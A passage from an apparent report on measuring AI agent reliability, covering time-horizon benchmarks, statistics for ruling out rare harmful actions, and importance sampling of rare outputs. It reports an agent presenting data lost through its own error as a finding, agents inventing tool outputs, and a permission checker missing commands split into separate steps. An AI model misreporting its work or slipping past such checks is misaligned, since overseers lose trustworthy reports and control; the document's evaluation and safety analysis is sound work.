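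The logistic curve's shallower slope implies that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. This may be because agents recover from their errors, or because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent can't do some kinds of task at any length, those lower its success rate on short tasks, while the kinds it can do keep its success rate higher on long ones. An agent that can't do 2% of even the shortest tasks never reaches 99% success, so it has no 99% horizon.

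In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, and fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Limiting an agent to 3-minute tasks rather than 30-minute ones may therefore reduce its failures much less than either curve in the table suggests.

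### How the decline differs by kind of work

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks, three times each with two versions of the agent software, for 23,392 runs in all. It sorted the tasks by how long they take a human and by kind of work. Each score below is the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance and averaged over all ten models.

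| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, scores fell by half in software engineering but barely changed in document processing. The time a person needs is probably a poor measure of length for document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. A company that wants to limit unsupervised work by task length might do better to measure length in expected tool calls.

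The models also ranked differently on short tasks than on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 92.9% to 79.8%. Missing data can hide such a decline. In a pilot, some free accounts reached their daily limit after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the measured success rate by up to 15%.

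Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts, but most of their results for 30-to-120-minute tasks don't support this. For tasks four times as long as the shortest ones, compounding predicts the success rate on the shortest tasks raised to the fourth power. That prediction is too low for eight of the ten models. For DeepSeek V3 it is 74%, and the model achieved 84.8%. Qwen3 30B, one of the paper's two examples, is an exception. It succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 33% (0.758^4), but it achieved only 22.2%. Six of the ten models did fall short of the prediction on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, but average success then levelled off, at 50.5% for 30 to 120 minutes and 52.1% beyond that. This pattern looks more like a falling hazard rate than a constant or rising one.

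As further evidence that errors persist, the researchers cite runs that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Another possible explanation is that the first subtask of a long task is harder. Giving agents a notepad to record what they had learned didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks, and it made some of them worse.

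The study also tried to detect "meltdown", where an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool outputs. A program looks at the last five tool calls and computes the entropy of the mix of tools:

H = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

where p_i is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Five calls to one tool give 0, and five calls to five different tools give the maximum of 1.61. The program reports a meltdown when H exceeds a threshold and has also jumped since five calls earlier.

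The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the ambitious strategies those models pursue, but the measure may simply penalize agents for using a variety of tools, as when an agent reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and looks up the error message. An agent that keeps repeating one call scores 0, so the measure can't detect the most obvious kind of loop. The researchers used a separate rule to stop a run after three identical calls within six steps. Before using this measure as an automated monitor, a company would need to check how many alarms come from runs that go on to succeed.

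### Longer tasks and weak judgment

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short for the best agents. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. The 50% horizon measured for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs.

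Estimates for newer models were even less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

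METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months.

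The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, it changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. But if METR's human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. Such an error matters little for comparing one year's models with the next, but it matters a lot for deciding which tasks an agent may do alone now.

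The update also found that agents are weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because developers can train models most easily on work that a program can check. Human reviewers are often there for the work that a program can't check, so a week-long horizon on checkable tasks is a poor reason to remove them.

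### Success rates in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A single approval rule for all research tasks would be too strict for the monitoring or too loose for the serving code.

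These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the average will understate the progress.

More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's earlier data. If a company counts the tasks that needed help as successes, it measures the agent and its supervisor together, and the success rate could fall sharply without the supervisor.

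A success rate of 46% at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below a work week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. For the best models of 1 September, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's internal data. When he compares the same models on both scales, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

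Naam is probably right that METR's horizons don't carry over to ordinary research, but the ratios are uncertain. He inferred the METR figures from scores on another index of AI capabilities. The human times may not be comparable either, since METR times newcomers, whereas a company's researchers already know their projects. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible or too vague to complete, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks.

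METR expects a gap between agents' results on its tasks and in real work, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch sets for its employees. In October the leading agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it, so an agent can earn 65% in partial credit without producing any acceptable work.

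One of the failures shows how an early error can spread through a long task. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed the work.

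Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch now partly automates a simpler job, basic chart-making, in its daily work. It dropped this job from the October test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Someone still has to catch the bad charts, but they are usually easy to spot and redo.

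## How many clean runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

A company can let an agent make charts while knowing only roughly how often it fails, because a bad chart is easy to redo. Before the company stops reviewing work that could delete a database, someone has to show that such failures are very rare. The best available evidence is usually a long series of test runs without a failure, which sets an upper limit on the failure rate but never proves that it is zero.

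### The rule of three

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest failure rate that N clean runs leave plausible, the evaluator asks at which p such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

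p ≈ 3/N

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 run in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, so ruling out the same failure rate takes about 4,600 clean runs.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. This is different from a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from the assessor's beliefs before the test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

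The table assumes that a run costs $5, including the grading.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, no failures | Cost | Runs needed, one failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | 4,740 | $24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million | 474,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $15 million | 4.74 million | $24 million |

An agent that only just meets a target of 1 failure in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 clean runs. An agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 4,300 to have an even chance of passing, and about 1 in 58,000 to have a 95% chance.

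For short records, the exact limit 1 − 0.05^(1/N) is better than 3/N. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use it to criticize the practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. The chance that the next action fails is a different quantity, and it is 1 in 12 if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.

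The limit applies to each action, so Taneja and Weber advise a company with a quarterly failure budget to use that budget to calculate the failure rate per action that it has to rule out.

### What one failure does

If some runs fail, the exact upper limit is the rate at which so few failures would have only a 5% chance. For one failure in N runs, that means solving

(1 − p)^N + N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1) = 0.05

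which gives p ≈ 4.7/N. Two failures give about 6.3/N. A single failure therefore raises the limit by 58%, or requires 58% more runs for the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives exact numbers for a less demanding target, a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence: 45 test episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The error bars that usually accompany benchmark scores don't work for rare failures. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that these error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. When failures are rare, even thousands of runs may be too few, because the approximation needs a reasonable number of failures. With no failures, the usual error bar has zero width, and with one failure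 in 10,000 runs, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.03%, compared with 0.056% from the exact two-sided formula.

Evaluators also have to decide on the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 3,000, see one failure and extend the test to 4,740. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in 3,000 runs or one in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

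Restarting the count from zero after every failure is much worse. Taneja and Weber propose requiring 59 consecutive clean approvals to rule out a 5% failure rate, with any rejection resetting the count. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% needs 392 approvals on average to pass, and present this as the effort the rule requires. But the rule is supposed to exclude such an agent, and with unlimited attempts the agent is certain to pass eventually. Sequential tests avoid this by accounting for repeated looks at the data.

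After developers fix the cause of a failure, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the old runs, as developers may want to do. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall this older result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The same approach seems sensible for agents, because a new line in the prompt may prevent one deletion without making the agent more careful in general.

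### Why 100,000 runs can be worth 200

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With 100 tasks, 1,000 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 runs give about as much information as 200 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5%, compared with 0.003% if all 100,000 runs were independent.

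To see where the 1.5% comes from, suppose the agent fails half the time on a few dangerous kinds of task and never on the others. Twenty runs of a dangerous task would almost certainly reveal the problem, so a thousand runs would add very little. The remaining uncertainty is about how many tasks are dangerous, and the test sampled only 100 tasks. By the rule of three, up to 3% of tasks could be dangerous, and the agent would fail half of its runs on those, which gives an overall failure rate of up to 1.5%.

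Spending the same 100,000 runs on more tasks gives a much lower limit:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective runs | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,980 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18,200 | 0.016% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

The effective sample size is only an approximation for rare failures, because the limit also depends on how the failure rates vary between tasks. If they follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit for the first design is about 0.4%, still more than 100 times the naive figure.

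Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. They have to assume a value or borrow one from milder, more common failures. Correlation also has a large effect on ordinary benchmark scores. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, cites a finding by Miller that standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated sampling of the same item. If the standard error triples, the effective sample size is only a ninth of the number of runs.

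### Why copies of one model fail together

A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and training, so their mistakes are less independent than those of a thousand employees. Random sampling of words makes their runs differ, but it doesn't give them different knowledge. The copies often share a system prompt and tools as well, and when a provider updates the model, every copy changes at once.

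Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

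Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain one reason. Some inputs are harder than others, so the failure of one version suggests a hard input, on which the next version is also more likely to fail. If θ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, then

P(two versions both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random half of those and on no others. They fail together on one input in 400. If their failures were independent across all inputs, their average failure rate of 0.5% would make that one in 40,000. Models from different developers probably have the same problem, since they are trained on much of the same text and many of the same tasks are hard for them.

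### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, such as finding a password, logging in and copying files out. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often divide such a task into milestones and run the agent a few times from just before each one. A clean record then means the agent never reached the next milestone.

What this record is worth depends on what a failed attempt erases, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show. Suppose the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p and may make B attempts in all, counting every try at a milestone. If each failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all the milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing is about

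B × p^k

If it keeps its progress, the chance is about

(B × p)^k / k!

Suppose an agent has failed ten test attempts at each of a task's four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results support this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A control that ends the session and wipes the agent's files after a blocked action could therefore let the same results support about 17 times as many attempts.

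This calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever it has done or learned by then. The test doesn't check this assumption, and an agent that remembers earlier sessions or gets hints from a user could easily violate it.

### Graders when failures are rare

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 1 good run in 10,000. In a million runs there are 10 failures, and the grader catches 9. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real failures. Counting every alarm as a failure would give a rate of about 1 in 9,200, which is about 11 times the true rate.

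Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't work well either. If the false alarm rate is really 1.1 in 10,000, there are 10 extra false alarms, as many as there are true failures.

It is better to have people recheck every alarm, which here means reading 109 runs out of a million. Taneja and Weber did this for 100 alarms from a program that looks for forbidden actions in the instruction files that agents download, and 92% were correct (95% confidence interval 84.8% to 96.5%). Its task was easier because it flagged more than 2% of the files, and a few false alarms barely matter when the target is that common.

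Rechecking alarms can't reveal the failures that the grader missed. Sampling the runs it passed is hopeless, because they contain one failure in about a million. Evaluators can instead plant known failures among the runs and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, they divide the number of confirmed failures by 0.9, so 9 confirmed failures become an estimate of 10. The planted cases don't determine the 90% precisely, since the confidence interval runs from 82% to 95%. For a record with no confirmed failures, the rule of three becomes

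p ≈ 3 / (N × share of failures the grader catches)

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit that clean runs put on the failure rate. Planting failures to measure how many the grader misses may give too low a figure, because real failures may be harder to spot. Nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of, either. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, such as an unannounced change to a backup schedule, no number of clean runs can rule it out.

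### The argument that testing is not enough

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits long before language models. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

Littlewood and Strigini made the argument in Bayesian terms. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

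t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, an assessor would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before giving the system even odds of running another billion without one.

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles,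 which would take about 400 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate.

Ruling out a rare failure still takes too long when faults are fixed as they appear. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure data of a test program and found that the program would reach aviation's target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years.

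Voting among several versions doesn't avoid this problem either, because testing can't show that very reliable versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

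Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that can run through tests much faster than they meet the same number of cases in use. Agents have this advantage over aircraft software because evaluators can run many of them in parallel. The three million runs needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would take 57 years one after another at ten minutes each, but about two days with 10,000 agents working at once. The obstacle is then the cost, which at $5 a run is $15 million for a rate of one in a million and $15 billion for one in a billion. Importance sampling can reduce the cost if evaluators know where failures are likely.

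As long tests become easier to run, errors in the test environment and in the method for judging whether an answer is correct matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the failure rates that testing can demonstrate. That limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so engineers can move it.

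### Counting earlier evidence

An assessor can reduce the number of clean runs needed by including what they already knew about the agent. Bayesian statistics allows this, but it helps only if the starting belief contains real information. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after N clean runs is about 3/(N + 1), practically the same as the non-Bayesian limit. If earlier evidence is as good as 200,000 clean runs, the agent needs only 100,000 more to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000.

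Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about earlier products could be that strong. If all of the last n products from the same process met a target, and the assessor had no other opinion, the chance that the next one meets it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A developer whose last eight models were all safe enough would get a 90% probability that the ninth is too. Even this assumes that the ninth is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there was no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. There is no good measure for language models either, and they can change in unexpected ways from one version to the next. Earlier evidence applies best when a new customer uses the same model, prompt and tools for similar tasks.

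### Assuming the worst starting belief

Few assessors can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only a few beliefs, such as a 90% chance that the rate is below some value. The method then finds the least favourable probability distribution consistent with those beliefs. Typically, this distribution puts as much weight as the beliefs allow on failure rates low enough for the agent to pass the test but high enough to cause trouble later.

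Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more clean requests this caution requires. Their assessor wants a 99% probability that a program will handle the next 46 requests correctly. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 clean requests are enough. If the assessor applies that same belief only to the probabilities of three broad ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on the ranges. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 if all rates start out equally likely and 52,320 to 62,567 in the worst case. For some starting beliefs, no number of clean requests is enough after a failure.

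The method can also require less testing than the classical approach. When *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied it to RAND's question, the cars needed 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, because the assessor already had good reason to think they were safe. But after 43 deaths, the cars needed 10 to 20 times more miles than other methods required.

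The calculation assumes that test requests resemble real ones and that failures are independent. Agents often violate both assumptions, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change the results considerably. The starting beliefs are even harder to justify. Engineers can reasonably believe that a short program they have proved correct may have no faults, but nobody has comparable grounds for believing this about a language model. A company can use conservative inference to see how much its conclusion depends on its assumptions, but the method probably won't save many test runs.

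### Relying on the design

The most useful response is to design the system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend using few interacting parts, with failures that are simple to model. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower rate had to add a separate safety mechanism.

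This approach carries over to agents, since much of the system around the model is ordinary software. Suppose a company will accept one unauthorized deletion per 10 million runs. Showing this for the agent alone would take 30 million clean runs and cost $150 million. The company could instead test the agent and a permission check separately. 30,000 clean runs could show that the agent attempts such a deletion at most once in 10,000 runs, and 3,000 clean trials could show that the check lets through at most 1 attempt in 1,000. The runs would cost $150,000 and the trials very little. If the two failures are independent, the rates multiply to 1 in 10 million.

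A check written in ordinary code doesn't share the model's blind spots but may have its own. Taneja and Weber tested their action checker on disguised versions of dangerous commands. It recognized all 20 commands that were wrapped inside another command, but none of the three in which the agent downloaded a file, made it executable and ran it in separate steps. If an agent tends to work in separate steps, the check will fail when the company needs it, and trials with wrapped commands wouldn't reveal this.

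The argument also depends on keeping the check. If the company removes it, the remaining evidence is 30,000 clean runs, which support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

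## Estimating failures too rare to observe by ordinary testing

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by ordinary testing takes three million runs without a failure. Some statistical methods need far fewer runs because they either make failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards, or extrapolate from near misses. Engineers and physicists developed most of these methods long before language models existed. Researchers have begun to try them on language models, mostly on single responses from small models.

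### Unusual inputs and unlucky outputs

A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is unusual. It can also be rare because the model picks its words partly at random and only occasionally picks badly. The overall failure rate combines both sources:

failure rate = Σ (share of inputs that are x) × (chance of failure on x)

An agent that fails on one task in a million might always fail on one odd kind of task that makes up a millionth of its work. Repeating its usual tasks would then never reveal the problem. If every task instead carries the same one-in-a-million risk, an evaluator could estimate the failure rate by repeating a single task often enough.

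Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking only one answer per input can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

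The wording of the input mattered just as much. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the tested model, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a harmful answer when users word the same request differently.

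Most of the methods below measure only one of the two sources and hold the other fixed.

### How importance sampling works

To measure how often a model produces a rare output, an evaluator can sample from an altered version of the model that produces it more often. Each sample then gets a weight that corrects for the alteration:

weight = (probability of this output from the original model) / (probability of this output from the altered model)

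estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of samples)

Suppose the original model fails in one response out of a million and the altered model fails in 10% of its responses. In 10,000 responses, the original model would produce 0.01 failures on average, so the evaluator would almost certainly see none. The altered model would produce about 1,000 failures. If those failures have an average weight of 1 in 100,000, their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 responses gives the correct rate of one in a million.

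The precision depends on two things, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain: how often the altered model fails, and how much the weights of its failures vary. With N samples, the standard error as a share of the true rate is

√((1 − r + D) / (r × N))

where r is the share of the altered model's samples that fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. If all the weights in the example are equal, D is zero and the standard error is 3%. Ordinary sampling would take about 1.1 billion responses to be as precise. If the standard deviation of the weights is ten times their mean, D is 100 and the standard error rises to 32%.

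Keeping the weights similar gets harder as outputs get longer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weight of a text is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability for the token divided by the altered model's. If the original model gives every token a probability 10% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 117 after 50 tokens and about 10^41 after 1,000.

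The same arithmetic works for unusual inputs. The evaluator tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, then weights each result by how often that input actually occurs.

### Looking for the inputs that fail

Wu and Hilton introduced low-probability estimation for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). According to Yang and colleagues, they used importance sampling over random inputs to estimate how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. The same input always leads to the same most likely token, so all the rarity comes from the inputs.

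*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from single tokens to whole answers, where five nines means 99.999% success. The researchers turned school maths problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. A small model answered each version several times, and the researchers took the majority answer. This removes occasional slips and leaves the versions the model consistently gets wrong.

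The versions of a problem that a model failed had a lot in common. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one of these failures, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. To find such patterns, the researchers' program first picks names and numbers at random and records which versions fail. Over ten rounds, it increasingly picks the values that led to failures. A fixed share of the picks stays random, which prevents any version's weight in the failure-rate estimate from becoming very large.

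With majority votes over 16 answers, the method cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 156 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. This was the largest reduction, and more than half of the reductions with 16 answers were below threefold. With votes over four answers, the same model on the same template needed only 6% fewer samples than ordinary testing. Random slips can happen on any version, so the method has no small group of inputs to concentrate on until voting removes those slips. It would probably reduce testing little for an agent that makes one attempt at each task, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may work less well without voting.

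Despite the title, most of the failure rates the researchers estimated were well above 1 in 100,000. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math on 0.061%, a real difference between two models that both score above 99.9%. For combinations with no failures, the researchers used the ordinary upper limit from a million samples, 0.00053%.

### Estimating unlucky outputs

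Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for the other source of rarity, where a fixed request seldom produces a harmful answer. They drew 1,000 answers from an altered model and compared the weighted estimate with a count from 10,000 answers sampled normally from the original model. The two mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain 0.05 harmful answers on average. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make things up, and importance sampling saved more samples for the rarer behaviour.

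This comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures, because the researchers left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. A company would most need the method for these requests. One of the researchers' estimates is 5 in a trillion, about 20 million times lower than the lowest rate they could confirm with 10,000 answers.

Yang and colleagues studied events whose true probability they could calculate, such as whether a particular word appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token at each step, so each run provides information about the word even if the word never appears. This gave them accurate reference values for events as rare as one in a billion. Estimating a probability that small by counting occurrences would have taken about 100 billion runs for a relative standard error of 10%.

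Importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. These figures are for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token outputs from the small model GPT-2. Preparing the altered model takes far more computing time than drawing the 1,100 samples, but importance sampling still reduced total computing time about 950-fold.

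The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, importance sampling needed between 2 and 196 times fewer samples. With preparation included, it took more work than ordinary sampling for all but the rarest of the five events (about 4 in a million). Losing a database also takes several actions that can happen in different orders, so these results may be a better guide to agents than the single-word ones.

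Yang and colleagues also explain why average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, can mislead. An estimate can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any amount, so a method that always underestimates gets a good score. Their estimates were worst for a word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, where they were systematically too low, yet the squared error improved most for that word.

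Importance sampling can also work with an unaltered model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take a text written by the original model, cut it off at some point and have the same model write a new ending. Their program tends to keep versions that score higher for the behaviour of interest, and later corrects for this bias. They tested the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes very hard-to-read text. The method reached scores that never appeared in four million ordinarily sampled stories, while generating about the same amount of text.

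The texts that scored as hard were mostly unsophisticated. One was about a friend named "Trurururu", whose name went on for dozens of syllables. The readability formula counts long words as difficult, so repeating a syllable many times produces an extreme score. Evaluators who estimate a tail should read some of the examples in it, because the score may be measuring a different failure from the one they meant to measure.

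Dorman and colleagues could not check their rarest estimates against independent values. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than Yang and colleagues' own method used. A related method, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), has produced probability estimates near 1 in 10,000.

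### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

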